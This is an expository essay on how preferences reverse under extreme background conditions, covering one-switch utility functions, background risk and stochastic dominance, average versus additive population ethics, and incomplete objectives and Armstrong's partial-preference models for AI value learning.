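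Gambles can also test whether utility is additive. Fishburn's *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* defines independence as indifference between certain pairs of gambles and proves that utility is additive if it holds. Suppose a coin toss decides whether tomorrow will be −5 or 15 degrees. One contract supplies a unit of heating only if it is −5, and another only if it is 15. Both offer an even chance of heating and an even chance of each temperature, so a household with additive utility would be indifferent between them. But the household in this example prefers the first contract, because the unit is worth 25 on the cold day and only 5 on the mild one.

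Both tests would show that heating loses value as the weather warms, but not that it keeps losing value at the same rate above 15 degrees. Another household might value a unit at 20 − T up to 15 degrees and at 5 above that. It would give the same answers in both tests and never switch. Everyone knows what a hot room feels like and can therefore reject this possibility for heating. In an unfamiliar situation, people may have to guess whether the value keeps falling at the same rate or levels off.

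### Bell's one-switch rule

A description of a bet usually leaves out how rich the person already is, so wealth is a natural background variable. Here wealth is a known sum; if it is uncertain, the person faces what economists call background risk. David Bell's *One-Switch Utility Functions and a Measure of Risk* (1988) considers how wealth affects the choice between two gambles. It suggests that it may seem reasonable for a person either to prefer the same gamble at every level of wealth or to change preference at one critical level. Under this one-switch rule, someone who switches from gamble A to gamble B as they get richer won't return to A if they get richer still.

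Denuit, Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger (2011), in *When Ross meets Bell*, explain the idea with two lotteries. One has the higher average payoff but also the worst possible outcome. A poor person who dislikes risk is likely to choose the other lottery to avoid that outcome. As the person gets richer, the worst outcome matters less, and eventually they choose the lottery with the higher average.

Under some utility functions, a change in wealth never switches the ranking of two gambles. If utility is linear, people choose the gamble with the higher average payoff at any wealth. If it is exponential, ae^(cw) + b, extra wealth multiplies the exponential term in both gambles' expected utility by the same positive number, so the ranking stays the same. According to Li (2022), in *One-switch Utility Functions and Applications*, these are the only two kinds with no switches, and Bell proved that only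 four families satisfy the one-switch rule. The last column below gives the difference in expected utility between two gambles, where p and q depend on the gambles but not on wealth w.

| Family | Utility of wealth | Difference between two gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | aw² + bw + c | p + qw |
| Linear plus exponential | aw + be^(cw) | p + qe^(cw) |
| Linear times exponential | (aw + b)e^(cw) | e^(cw)(p + qw) |
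| Sum of two exponentials | ae^(bw) + ce^(dw) | e^(bw)(p + qe^((d−b)w)) |

Exponentials are always positive, so the ones outside the brackets can't change the sign. The rest is a constant plus a multiple of a quantity that only rises or only falls with wealth, so, as with the heating, it can cross zero at most once.

Two of the four families, the quadratic and the linear-times-exponential, are implausible. Li notes that risk aversion increases with wealth in both, so a millionaire would be more nervous about a $100 bet than a student would be. A sum of two exponentials can avoid this. Bell also required that extremely rich people be nearly indifferent to risk, which leaves only the linear-plus-exponential family.

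Take a person with the utility function u(w) = w − 100e^(−0.05w), where w is wealth in thousands of dollars. They can accept an even chance of winning 12 or losing 10, or they can do nothing. The bet is worth 1 on average. To find out when they accept it:

1. Without the bet, their utility is w − 100e^(−0.05w).
2. With the bet, their expected utility is w + 1 − 100e^(−0.05w) × (e^(−0.6) + e^(0.5))/2.
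3. The last fraction is about 1.0988, so the bet changes their expected utility by 1 − 9.88e^(−0.05w).
4. This is zero when e^(0.05w) = 9.88, which gives a wealth of about 45.8.

The person refuses the bet when their wealth is below about $45,800 and accepts it when their wealth is above that. The bet would lower their expected utility by 2.63 at $20,000 and raise it by 0.82 at $80,000. As wealth grows, the exponential term shrinks towards zero and the gain approaches 1, the bet's average payoff, so the preference never switches back.

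A researcher who observed this person only when their wealth was below $40,000 would have seen them refuse every time. The exponential function −e^(−0.05w) matches those refusals, but it also predicts refusal when the person has $10 million, which is the same mistake as recommending heating at 35 degrees.

Bell's paper also extends the one-switch rule to streams of payments. Under a one-switch discount function, the preference between two streams changes at most once as all the payments move further into the future. Nina Anchugina develops this case in *One-Switch Discount Functions* (2017).

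### One switch with several attributes

Wealth does not have to be the background variable, and the gambles do not have to be about money. Abbas and Bell (2011), in *One-Switch Independence for Multiattribute Utility Functions*, call X one-switch independent of Y if the preference between any two lotteries over X changes at most once as Y varies. They argue that this is a natural generalization of utility independence. Abbas gives the example of someone buying a house, who can't be sure of its quality when they sign. They may settle for house B because of their finances and switch to house A when they are richer, but they would not then go back to B however rich they became. The condition holds if and only if:

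u(x, y) = g₀(y) + g₁(y)[f₁(x) + f₂(x)φ(y)]

The function φ must be monotonic, meaning it only rises or only falls. At a given y, g₀(y) is the utility of the worst x, and g₁(y) is the gap in utility between the worst x and the best, which must be positive. The curve f₁ is the person's utility for x at the lowest level of y, and f₂ is the change in that curve from the lowest level of y to the highest. The value φ(y) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of that change has taken place.

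When someone compares two lotteries over x at the same y, g₀ cancels and g₁ only scales the difference. The sign depends on the difference in expected f₁ plus φ(y) times the difference in expected f₂, which is a + bz with φ(y) in place of z. If house A is 0.2 behind house B on f₁ and 0.5 ahead on f₂, the buyer prefers B when φ(y) is below 0.4 and A when it is above. If f₂ is zero everywhere, y never affects the comparison, and the formula reduces to utility independence.

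This makes it easier to look for reversals. If a buyer prefers house A at both the lowest and highest levels of wealth considered, they prefer it at every level in between. If they prefer different houses at the two ends, their preference switches once in between. But the analyst has to ask about both ends, and can conclude nothing about wealth outside that range.

Abbas and Bell's *Ordinal One-Switch Utility Functions* applies the same idea to sure outcomes when preferential independence fails. The preference between any two levels of one attribute can change at most once as another attribute goes from low to high. The heating example meets this condition because every preference for more heating over less switches at 20 degrees. Different pairs could also switch at different temperatures. For example, a household might no longer want a third unit of heating at 10 degrees but still want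 a first unit at 18.

Tsetlin and Winkler (2012), in *Multiattribute One-Switch Utility*, also generalize the rule, but they define the background as the person's starting amounts of all the attributes together. They require that the preference between two lotteries switch at most once as those amounts increase, and they prove that a sum of two exponentials can approximate every utility function that meets this condition. Abbas and Bell (2012), in *One-Switch Conditions for Multiattribute Utility Functions*, offer a hierarchy of conditions that limit the number of switches. The weaker conditions leave the analyst more functions to choose from.

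Assuming that attributes are independent when they are not can lead to many wrong decisions. Abbas reports a sensitivity analysis in which about 25% of decisions could be incorrect if an analyst used a multiplicative function for attributes that depended on each other in a particular way. Tossing a coin would get 50% wrong. The 25% figure comes from comparing two families of functions, so the error rate for people's actual decisions could be higher or lower.

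### Preferences that switch twice

The logarithm is one of the most common utility functions for wealth, and it breaks the one-switch rule. Li works through an example from Clemen and Reilly in which a person with u(w) = ln w chooses between two gambles:

- A gives a 20% chance of winning $10,000 and an 80% chance of winning $1,000.
- B gives a 90% chance of winning $3,000 and a 10% chance of losing $2,000.

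| Wealth | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B | Preferred gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | 8.415 | 8.373 | A |
| $5,000 | 8.883 | 8.889 | B |
| $10,000 | 9.425 | 9.424 | A |

The person's preference switches from A to B when their wealth reaches about $3,400, and back to A at about $9,040. With $2,500, they avoid B because losing $2,000 would nearly ruin them. With $5,000, they could survive that loss, and B becomes attractive because it almost always pays $3,000, while A usually pays only $1,000. With $10,000, they can ignore most of the variation, and they prefer A because its average is higher, $2,800 against $2,500.

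Someone who tested this person only at $2,500 and $10,000 would find the same preference both times and might conclude that wealth made no difference. Checking both ends of the range is enough only if the one-switch rule holds. Logarithmic utility has decreasing risk aversion, meaning that richer people are more willing to take a given risk. So the example confirms a warning in Bell's paper that decreasing risk aversion does not guarantee a single switch.

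The choice of utility function can reverse the ranking of the same two gambles at the same level of wealth. Li also evaluates A and B with a linear-plus-exponential function, u(w) = 0.0003w − 8.48e^(−w/2775). A person with this function prefers B at $2,500 and A at $5,000, while a person with logarithmic utility has the opposite preference at each level. At $10,000 they both prefer A. An analyst who had only seen people with $10,000 or more choose between these gambles would have no basis for picking one function over the other.

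Satchell and Pedersen (2001) observe that the preference between two fixed gambles typically changes at most once as wealth rises. This one-switch rule is a reasonable starting point for wealth, but other background variables can produce two switches. Many people want a window shut when it is freezing outside, open when it is mild, and shut again when it is 40 degrees. If they want it open between 15 and 30 degrees, their preference switches twice as the temperature rises, but only once as the temperature moves further from 22.5 degrees in either direction. An analyst can often restore the one-switch rule by changing the scale in this way, but must already know about both switches to find the right scale.

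Some reversals conflict with expected utility theory. In *Non-Allais Paradox and Context-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, Honda and Sun (2024) give an example with two lotteries that each have a 90% chance of paying nothing. With the remaining 10%, the first pays $150, while the second is equally likely to pay $100 or $200. The person in the example prefers the second, riskier lottery, but switches to the first when the shared 90% chance pays $90 instead of nothing. Under expected utility theory, changing that shared prize could never affect the choice, because it adds the same amount to the expected utility of both lotteries. Honda and Sun also report an experiment that documents reversals of this kind.

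They also show that several well-known alternatives to expected utility allow at most one change of preference as the shared prize rises. Their own theory uses different utility functions depending on how likely a disappointing prize is, and can allow some repeated switching. Bell and Fishburn (2000), in *Utility Functions for Wealth*, had already worked out which utility functions satisfy the one-switch condition under three alternatives to expected utility. The one-switch limit is therefore an extra assumption that an analyst can combine with different theories of choice, and it needs separate evidence for each one.

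### Why weights depend on the range

Even without any interaction between attributes, a model can fail when one of them takes values outside the range the analyst had in mind. People often say things like "commuting time matters twice as much to me as salary", but this has no definite meaning until we know which commutes and salaries they are comparing.

A hypothetical job seeker values each extra $1,000 of salary at one point and each minute off the commute at half a point. The jobs on offer pay between $50,000 and $60,000, with commutes of 20 to 60 minutes, so going from worst to best is worth 10 points for salary and 20 for the commute. Analysts commonly score each attribute from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best, as Abbas does with his reference levels, and multiply the scores by weights that add to one. Here the weights are 1/3 for salary and 2/3 for the commute.

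Then better-paid jobs appear, raising the top salary to $90,000. The job seeker's values have not changed, but the full range of salaries is now worth 40 points, so the correct weights are 2/3 for salary and 1/3 for commuting. If the analyst stretches the salary scale to $90,000 and keeps the old weights, a minute of commuting counts as $2,000 in the model instead of $500.

That is enough to reverse a ranking. One job pays $80,000 with a 50-minute commute, and another pays $65,000 with a 30-minute commute. The first job is 15 points better on salary and 10 points worse on commuting, so the job seeker prefers it. With the old weights, the first job's salary advantage is 15/40 × 1/3, or 0.125, and the second job's commuting advantage is 20/40 × 2/3, or 0.333. The model therefore recommends the second job, even though the job seeker's preferences have not changed.

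The analyst can correct this by multiplying the salary weight by four, because the new range is four times as wide, and then rescaling the weights to add up to one. But this works only if an extra $1,000 is worth the same at $85,000 as at $55,000. If it is worth less at the higher salary, the analyst has to ask the job seeker again, because the answers about the old range don't show how much less.

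If the attributes interact, no constant weight will fix the model. Between −5 and 15 degrees, a unit of heating is worth 15 on average. If the researcher then collects data from −5 to 35 degrees, the average falls to 5. A model with a constant weight of 5 still recommends heating at 35 degrees, even though the data now include such days. The model will get the hot days right only if the value of heating depends on the temperature.

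## Very large background risks and populations

In the examples so far, the background had a known value, such as a temperature of 35 degrees or a wealth of $5,000. But someone deciding about a small bet usually doesn't know exactly how rich they will be. They may lose their job or fall ill, and the price of their house may change. This uncertainty, which they face whatever they decide about the bet, is their background risk. In the theorems below, the background risk is also independent of the bet, so the result of one gives no information about the other. Some background risks are so large that they determine the ranking of two bets for nearly everyone. In ethics, a very large population unaffected by a decision can determine a ranking in a similar way.

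### Background risk and caution

One might expect people with uncertain incomes to avoid further risks. Gollier and Pratt (1996), in *Risk Vulnerability and the Tempering Effect of Background Risk*, examined which utility functions imply this behavior. They call a utility function "risk vulnerable" if adding an unfair background risk (one with an average payoff of zero or less) makes the person more averse to every other independent risk. Equivalently, an unfair background risk can never make an undesirable bet desirable.

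Gollier and Kimball (2018), in *Toward a Systematic Approach to the Economic Effects of Risk*, write the condition with the standard measure of risk aversion, −u″(w)/u′(w), which is larger when the utility curve bends more sharply at wealth w. For every unfair background risk Z:

−E[u″(w + Z)] / E[u′(w + Z)] ≥ −u″(w) / u′(w)

E is the average over the possible values of Z. The left side measures the person's aversion to small bets when they face Z, and the right side measures it when their wealth is certain.

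Logarithmic utility meets the condition. Suppose someone with u(w) = ln w has $10,000 and is offered a bet with an even chance of winning $1,150 or losing $1,000. They accept, because the average of ln 11,150 and ln 9,000 is slightly above ln 10,000. Now suppose a separate coin toss will make them $5,000 richer or $5,000 poorer. By the measure above, their aversion to small bets rises by two-thirds, and they refuse the same bet. Their expected wealth is unchanged, but they might now have only $5,000, and losing another $1,000 would then hurt a great deal.

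Background risk does not make every risk-averse person more cautious. It has no effect on someone with exponential utility, provided their expected utility is finite. Someone with quadratic utility becomes less cautious if the background risk has a negative average, because their risk aversion increases with wealth. For people whose risk aversion r(w) decreases with wealth, Gollier and Pratt give a sufficient condition for greater caution, r″ ≥ r′r. Since r′ is negative, the condition holds whenever r falls more and more slowly as wealth rises. According to Gollier and Kimball, r has this convex shape for all familiar utility functions, so greater caution is a reasonable default for people who become bolder as they get richer.

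### Noise that makes one bet better for everyone

Background risk can also make people prefer the riskier option. The theorem that shows this uses first-order stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if, for every sum of money, its chance of yielding at least that sum is no lower than the other's, and for some sums it is higher. For example, an even chance of $20 or $5 dominates an even chance of $20 or nothing. Anyone who prefers more money to less, and who cares only about the probabilities of the final amounts, will choose the dominating option, however cautious they are.

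Most bets neither dominate the alternative nor are dominated by it. For example, an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10 has a positive average. But taking the bet gives only a 50% chance of avoiding a loss, while refusing it gives 100%, so a cautious person can refuse.

Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, proved that if X and Y are any two bets with finite averages and X has the higher one, there is some independent noise Z such that X + Z stochastically dominates Y + Z. The converse also holds, so no independent noise can make the bet with the lower average dominate. So someone who cautiously prefers Y when nothing else is uncertain must switch to X when they face Z, or choose a dominated option. Unlike the reversals in the previous section, this one does not depend on the shape of the person's utility function.

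To see why, let F_X(t) be the probability that X pays t or less. X dominates Y if F_Y(t) − F_X(t) is never negative and is sometimes positive. Take X to be the $11/$10 bet and Y to be refusing it. The difference is −½ for values of t between −10 and 0, and +½ between 0 and 11. The negative part has an area of 5 and the positive part an area of 5.5, and the remaining 0.5 is exactly the bet's average payoff. Adding noise with density f_Z replaces the difference at each point s with a weighted sum of the differences around it:

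F_(Y+Z)(s) − F_(X+Z)(s) = ∫ [F_Y(t) − F_X(t)] f_Z(s − t) dt

If the density is nearly flat over a stretch of $21, both parts get nearly the same weight, and the total is positive because the positive part is larger.

The difficult part of the proof is making this work at every s, including the far tails of the noise. If the noise has a lowest possible value, it fails there. Suppose the background can cost someone at most $5,000. If they take the bet, they could lose $5,010, which is impossible if they refuse, so accepting does not dominate. Normally distributed noise also fails, even though it has no lowest value. Further out in its left tail, its density changes by a larger percentage with each dollar, and eventually the negative part gets far more weight than the positive part. The noise needs heavier tails, in which extreme losses become rare more slowly.

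Pomatto and colleagues build such noise by mixing a normal distribution with a small amount of a heavier-tailed one. The heavier-tailed share can be as small as one likes if the normal distribution is wide enough. They cite evidence from Acemoglu and colleagues that important macroeconomic variables are roughly normal around the average but have heavier tails.

### How much noise it takes

Pomatto and colleagues consider a bet with an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10, and construct noise for it with a standard deviation of $3,525, about 99% of it normal. They also describe a single kind of noise with a standard deviation of $3,000 that works for every pair of bets paying between −$10 and $10 whose averages differ by at least $1. These standard deviations are hundreds of times the stakes, but many people face that much uncertainty about their income or the value of their home.

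Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, show that the noise does not have to be specially constructed, and that much less of it can be enough. Take Laplace noise, whose density falls by a constant percentage with each dollar away from the centre. Its scale λ sets how quickly the density falls, and its standard deviation is about 1.41λ. In the left tail, losing $10 multiplies the chance of ending up below any given level by e^(10/λ), and winning $11 multiplies it by e^(−11/λ). Taking the bet does not raise that chance if the average of the two factors is at most one:

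½(e^(10/λ) + e^(−11/λ)) ≤ 1

This holds when λ is at least about $110, which means a standard deviation of about $156. More generally, Mu and colleagues prove that accepting a bet with a positive average payoff is dominant whenever its riskiness is no greater than the size of the background risk. They define the riskiness R of a bet X by the equation E[e^(−X/R)] = 1, and the size of the background risk as the reciprocal of the fastest proportional rate at which its density rises. For Laplace noise, this size is λ.

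The table gives the standard deviations they calculate as sufficient for several even-chance bets. Logistic noise has a distribution much like the normal in the middle but with heavier tails.

| Win / lose | Laplace noise | Logistic noise | Normal noise, wealth can't fall below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11 / $10 | $156 | $200 | $3,319 |
| $110 / $100 | $1,557 | $1,997 | $10,498 |
| $550 / $500 | $7,785 | $9,984 | $23,526 |
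| $1,100 / $1,000 | $15,569 | $19,967 | $33,361 |

In the last column, average wealth is $100,000 and the person has limited liability, for example through bankruptcy. The far left tail then no longer matters, so even normal noise is enough. Mu and colleagues estimate that $100,000 in an S&P 500 index fund has a standard deviation of about $1,000 after one day and $15,000 after a year. If the fund's value follows a Laplace or logistic distribution, a day's uncertainty is more than enough for the $11/$10 bet, and a year's is enough for the $550/$500 bet.

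These thresholds apply to everyone who respects dominance, but much less background risk may be enough for some people to accept the bet. In prospect theory, a widely used account of how people choose under risk, people judge outcomes as gains and losses and give losses more than twice the weight of gains. With the usual parameters, such a person refuses the $11/$10 bet when nothing else is uncertain. Mu and colleagues calculate that the same person accepts it once the background risk has a standard deviation of between $44 and $62, depending on its shape. With that much background risk, losing $10 often only makes a larger gain slightly smaller, so the loss no longer gets the extra weight.

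A preference satisfies the equality reading if it holds at every fixed setting of the background, but it can still reverse when the background is uncertain. A person who follows prospect theory, and who counts gains and losses from their current wealth, refuses the bet at every known level of wealth but accepts it when they don't know their wealth. This cannot happen to someone who maximizes expected utility. Their expected utility under background risk is an average of their expected utilities at the fixed levels of wealth, so if refusing is better at every level, it is also better on average.

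The theorem seems to conflict with expected utility theory, because a person with exponential utility may refuse the bet at every level of wealth, yet accepting it is dominant once there is enough Laplace noise. Mu and colleagues point out that noise of that size makes the person's expected utility minus infinity whether they accept or refuse, so expected utility cannot rank the two choices. The same explanation reconciles the theorem with Gollier and Pratt's result. Their condition requires that risk aversion never increase with wealth, so if losses have no limit, a risk-averse person's utility falls at least exponentially as losses grow. Noise with tails heavy enough to reverse a refusal then has an expected utility of minus infinity. Whether background risk should make someone cautious or bold can therefore depend on how bad their worst outcomes are and whether anything, such as bankruptcy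 law, limits them.

### Judging one bet at a time

People do refuse such bets. Mu and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Barberis, Huang and Thaler, in which 71% of the clients of a US bank turned down a hypothetical even chance of winning $550 or losing $500. Their median wealth was over $10 million. If they had held $10 million in an index fund, its value after one day would have had a standard deviation of about $100,000.

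Mu and colleagues conclude that three assumptions cannot all be true of people who face this much background risk: that they avoid small favourable bets, that they respect dominance, and that they take their background risk into account. People often do avoid such bets, and few theorists want to give up dominance, which leaves the third assumption as the one to reject. On this account, people frame their choices narrowly, judging each risk by itself as though everything else were certain.

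Narrow framing explains the refusals without justifying them. Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker proved in 2009 that anyone who frames choices narrowly will make some choices that together form a dominated option, unless their risk aversion is the same at every level of wealth. A bank client who defends a refusal by saying they judged the one bet with other things equal was assuming that their wealth was certain, which it has probably never been. The standard range of this preference may therefore not include the client's actual circumstances, even on an ordinary day.

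The theorem can be applied in ethics, where the background is uncertainty about how good the world is as a whole. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) notes that maximizing expected value is plausible in ordinary cases but not in "Pascal's Mugging", in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of it outweighs the loss. Tarsney argues that an agent with enough background uncertainty can instead rely on stochastic dominance, which would support most of expected value's plausible recommendations and avoid most of its implausible ones.

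The condition for Laplace noise helps explain how dominance can distinguish these cases. Suppose a bet costs c and has a small probability p of paying a prize. However large the prize, accepting is dominant only if λ is at least about c/p. For a $5 bet with a 1% chance of winning, λ has to be at least about $500. If the chance is one in a billion, λ has to be at least about $5 billion. With moderate uncertainty, the agent must therefore take the ordinary bet if its expected value is high enough, but need not take the mugger's. But someone uncertain about the total value of the universe may face an enormous background risk, and with enough of it dominance would require some very improbable gambles too.

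It may seem odd that uncertainty about distant galaxies should affect whether to hand over a wallet. Philosophers have raised a similar objection to theories on which distant people affect whether it is good to have a child.

### Unseen people and the average

Average utilitarianism ranks worlds by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives in them. If n people with welfare w join N people whose average is W, the average changes by:

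n(w − W)/(N + n)

Adding people is therefore good if they are better off than the existing average and bad if they are worse off. Suppose 100 people have an average welfare of 3. Adding 10 people at 5 would raise the average to 3.18, so it would be an improvement.

Now suppose there are also 10,000 people at 8 on an undiscovered island. The overall average is about 7.95, and adding the same 10 people lowers it by about 0.003. The addition is now bad, although it makes nobody on the island worse off and the new people's lives are just as good as before. Only 67 islanders at 8 are enough to reverse the ranking, because they raise the overall average to just above 5, whereas 66 would leave it just below.

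In the early 1980s, the philosophers Jeff McMahan and Derek Parfit used this feature as an objection to average utilitarianism. If the ancient Egyptians had very good lives, they raise the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, which makes it more likely that having a child today is bad. But research in Egyptology surely has no bearing on whether to have a child. The objection applies even if the Egyptians' effect on the average is tiny, because a small effect can still change the sign of w − W.

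An average utilitarian could count only present and future people in the average. This excludes the Egyptians but not the islanders, who are alive and just as irrelevant to the couple's decision. It also makes the ranking of two possible futures depend on when someone makes the comparison, since people leave the average when they die.

Average utilitarians can also accept the conclusion. Their theory evaluates whole populations, so whether adding a child makes a population better depends on how well everyone else's life goes, just as whether a new pupil raises a class's average mark depends on the other pupils' marks. On this view, the objector confuses how good the child's life is with how the child's existence changes the value of the population. The reply is consistent, but it will persuade only those who already think that the value of a population is like a class average, and many people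 reject that comparison because of cases like the island.

The objector also has to offer an alternative. Total utilitarianism adds up everyone's welfare, so the Egyptians contribute the same amount to both options and don't affect the comparison. But it also implies that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller population of people with excellent lives, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Many egalitarian theories still count the Egyptians, because a new person's effect on inequality depends on how well off everyone else is or was.

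### When averages behave like sums

An axiology is a theory of which worlds are better than others. It is additive if the value of a world is the sum of the values that the individuals in it contribute, as in total utilitarianism but not average utilitarianism. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) prove that a wide range of non-additive axiologies come to agree with some additive axiology when the background population, which our choices do not affect, is large enough. Average utilitarianism, for example, converges to critical-level utilitarianism, which adds up the amount by which each person's welfare exceeds or falls short of a fixed level.

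Suppose a background population of M people has average welfare W. An option that adds n people raises the average by the sum of (w − W) over those people, divided by M + n, where w is each added person's welfare. When M is huge, M + n is almost the same for every option, so average utilitarianism ranks the options only by the sum, with W as the critical level.

Suppose one option creates 10 people at welfare level 9 and another creates 100 people at level 6. If nobody else exists, an average utilitarian prefers the first option. With background people at level 4, the total welfare in excess of that level is 10 × 5 = 50 for the first option and 100 × 2 = 200 for the second.

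| Background people at 4 | Average with 10 people at 9 | Average with 100 people at 6 | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 6.00 | 10 people |
| 20 | 5.67 | 5.67 | Equal |
| 1,000 | 4.05 | 4.18 | 100 people |

The average utilitarian switches to preferring the larger population whenever there are more than 20 background people at the same welfare level. The number of people then affects the ranking as well as how well they live, which is all that matters when the background population is small.

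Tarsney and Thomas also show that various egalitarian theories converge to prioritarianism, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, regardless of others' welfare. For example, one such theory takes total welfare and subtracts a penalty for each pair of people, equal to the gap between their welfare levels divided by twice the population size. Giving one unit of welfare to someone worse off than 90% of a very large population narrows 90% of that person's gaps and widens 10%, so the benefit is worth 1.4 units. The same benefit is worth only 0.6 units if it goes to someone better off than 90%. The few other people whom the decision affects hardly change these figures. Because the background population stays fixed, the value of the benefit depends almost entirely on the recipient's own welfare.

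The Egyptology objection still applies. Once the background is large enough, increasing its size no longer changes the ranking, but its average welfare still sets the critical level, below which adding a person makes the world worse. If historians discovered that most people in the past had lived much better than anyone thought, an average utilitarian would have to raise that level.

The convergence matters more for what Tarsney and Thomas call arguments from astronomical scale. For example, one might argue that the future could contain so many people that making their lives possible is more important than almost anything we can do for people today. This argument seems to assume an additive theory, but Tarsney and Thomas argue that real background populations may be large enough for it to work under average utilitarianism too. That depends partly on who counts, since including past people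 and animals would make the background much larger.

The background population needed to reverse a preference also depends on the size of the options. If both options in the table were a million times larger, with 10 million people at 9 or 100 million at 6, the switch point would rise from 20 background people to 20 million. A background large enough to reverse a preference about one family or one city may therefore be far too small to reverse a preference between two futures that each contain more people than have ever lived.

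## Objectives that leave variables out

When an extreme condition reverses someone's preference, they can usually notice that things have changed and choose differently. A machine that pursues a written objective can't do this unless its designers allowed for the change. Suppose a removal firm tells a new worker to carry the boxes to the van as fast as possible. The worker will still walk around the customer's sleeping dog, although nobody mentioned it. A robot given that instruction as its objective has no reason to avoid the dog unless hitting it would slow the robot down.

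Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what should happen in every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that the objectives people write for machines are incomplete in the same way, and that this is a fundamental problem, not merely the result of poor engineering. Human workers fill the gaps by considering the negative consequences of doing things their community considers wrong, and machines will need technical tools to do the same. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives several reasons for the gaps: designers make mistakes, some of the things people value are hard to measure, and a fuller objective takes more work to engineer.

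### Partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, a former researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted to build a machine's utility function out of many small human judgments. In *Partial preferences and models*, from March 2019, he describes each world by its foreground y and its background z. A partial preference is a judgment about two foreground values, y⁺ and y⁻:

(y⁺, z) ≻ (y⁻, z) for every z in Z

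Here Z is the set of possible backgrounds. In an example from a later post, *Toy model piece #4*, y⁺ is getting a chocolate ice cream and y⁻ is getting kicked in the groin.

The definition is a normality reading with an equality condition inside the normal range, although the words "for every z" suggest the equality reading. Armstrong says that background variables are irrelevant only within a reasonable range, and that Z includes the person's expectations about the world. Somebody with a deadly milk allergy would take the kick. But if the person who stated the preference has no allergy and never thought of one, worlds with the allergy are not in Z and don't count against the preference.

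Armstrong describes people's definitions of Z as "implicit, incomplete, and often wrong", and adds that this doesn't matter for the decision they are making. That is true for the person walking home, whose background stays ordinary. The flaws do matter to a designer who gives the preference to a machine, because the formula contains the symbol Z without describing where Z ends.

### From pairs of values to chains of worlds

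Armstrong soon found his definition too narrow, because it compares only two foreground values. It can't express "the more people smile, the better the world is", which ranks three smiling people above two and two above one. In *Toy model piece #1*, from July 2019, he replaced the definition with a preorder, a relation in which every world is at least as good as itself, and if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Each background has its own chain of worlds that differ only in how many people smile.

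To get a utility function, he spaced the worlds in each chain evenly around zero. A chain of five worlds gets the utilities −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and a chain of two gets −1 and 1. One reader objected with a pair of preferences. When everyone has enough food, water and shelter, more social connection is better. In extreme poverty, it is better to live in a country with a good safety net. With two worlds in each chain, the utilities are:

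| World | Utility |
|---|---|
| Basic needs met, much social connection | 1 |
| Basic needs met, little social connection | −1 |
| Extreme poverty, good safety net | 1 |
| Extreme poverty, no safety net | −1 |

A machine that maximized this function would choose extreme poverty with a safety net over a comfortable life with few friends. This is because we can't determine what a background contributes by itself, the term g(z) in the value function (a + bz)x + g(z), from any number of comparisons against that same background. Armstrong's default gives every chain the same average. A further preference for comfort over poverty could correct the mistake, but only if somebody stated it and gave it enough weight.

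Preorders also allow many structures more complicated than chains, and Armstrong needed an elaborate optimization procedure to turn those into utilities. In *Toy model piece #4*, from September 2019, he therefore tried a one-to-one map l from some worlds to others, where x is better than l(x). For the ice cream, l replaces the ice cream with a kick and leaves the rest of the world unchanged. For "n + 1 people is better than n people", l removes one person. Applying l repeatedly produces a chain that ends at an empty world.

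Two worlds that are n steps apart in a chain differ by n units of utility. Armstrong provisionally rescaled this difference to n/(m − 1), where m is the number of worlds in the chain. If a village can hold at most 1,000 people, its chain has 1,001 worlds, and one more villager adds 1/1,000 of a unit. If the Earth can hold 10 billion, one more person there adds a ten-billionth. The extra villager then counts ten million times as much as the extra person on Earth, although nobody expressed that preference. Armstrong said that extending these utilities to compare different chains would not work once several partial preferences had to be combined.

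Readers of *Toy model piece #4* noted that the map is equivalent to a special kind of preorder, and that it can't send apples to both bananas and peaches. The fruit preference can instead be split into two maps. Armstrong kept the map because it felt closer to what people have in their minds.

### When the background can't stay equal

The population example raises a problem for all three definitions. Armstrong imagines three backgrounds: an idyllic village, a human population confined to Earth, and a civilization that spans many stars and includes uploads (people running as computer programs). The village might hold thousands of people, the Earth perhaps trillions, and the civilization far more. A population of 10²⁰ makes sense in the civilization but not in the village.

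A world's population and background can't always be chosen separately. They can be for small changes, since a village of 300 can become a village of 301 and remain much the same. But adding 10²⁰ people would replace the village with something else, and a person who likes villages may count that as a loss.

Preferential independence assumes that both populations being compared are possible under every background condition. Where they aren't, nobody can test whether it holds. A villager may sincerely say that more people would be better, other things equal, without having any opinion about an interstellar civilization. The villager's preference doesn't reverse in that setting, because other things can no longer be equal.

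### Extending preferences to unfamiliar worlds

In June 2019, Armstrong published a plan for combining a person's partial preferences into one utility function. One step turns each partial preference into a full preference that compares all possible worlds on the relevant feature. A fear of being mugged, for example, might become a general aversion to violence and theft.

One reader objected that nobody knows how to do this. The reader valued positive conscious experiences but couldn't tell whether an arbitrary physical system contained a mind having one, and doubted that standard machine learning could solve such a hard philosophical problem. Armstrong replied that the problem belonged to a different step, which connects a person's concepts to things in the world, and agreed that standard machine learning was not yet good enough. The problem fits better in that step, but it remains unsolved.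 The reader's preference still can't guide anyone in a world full of simulated people until somebody decides which of those people are conscious.

*Full toy model for preference learning* shows how several extensions can fit the same preferences. A robot sorts blue eggs and red cubes into separate bins, and then purple eggs and purple cubes arrive. The robot could ignore them, count each one partly according to what it resembles, or sort them into extra bins. All three rules give the same result for every object the robot has handled before.

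Later, stranger objects appear. Some float, glow or change shape, and the robot can press a button to stop more from coming. If its utility function ignores unfamiliar objects, the robot gains nothing by pressing the button. If the function might count some of them as cubes or eggs, a cautious robot presses the button to avoid losing utility by mishandling them. Whether the robot is cautious in an extreme situation therefore depends on how someone has already extended its preferences to unfamiliar objects.

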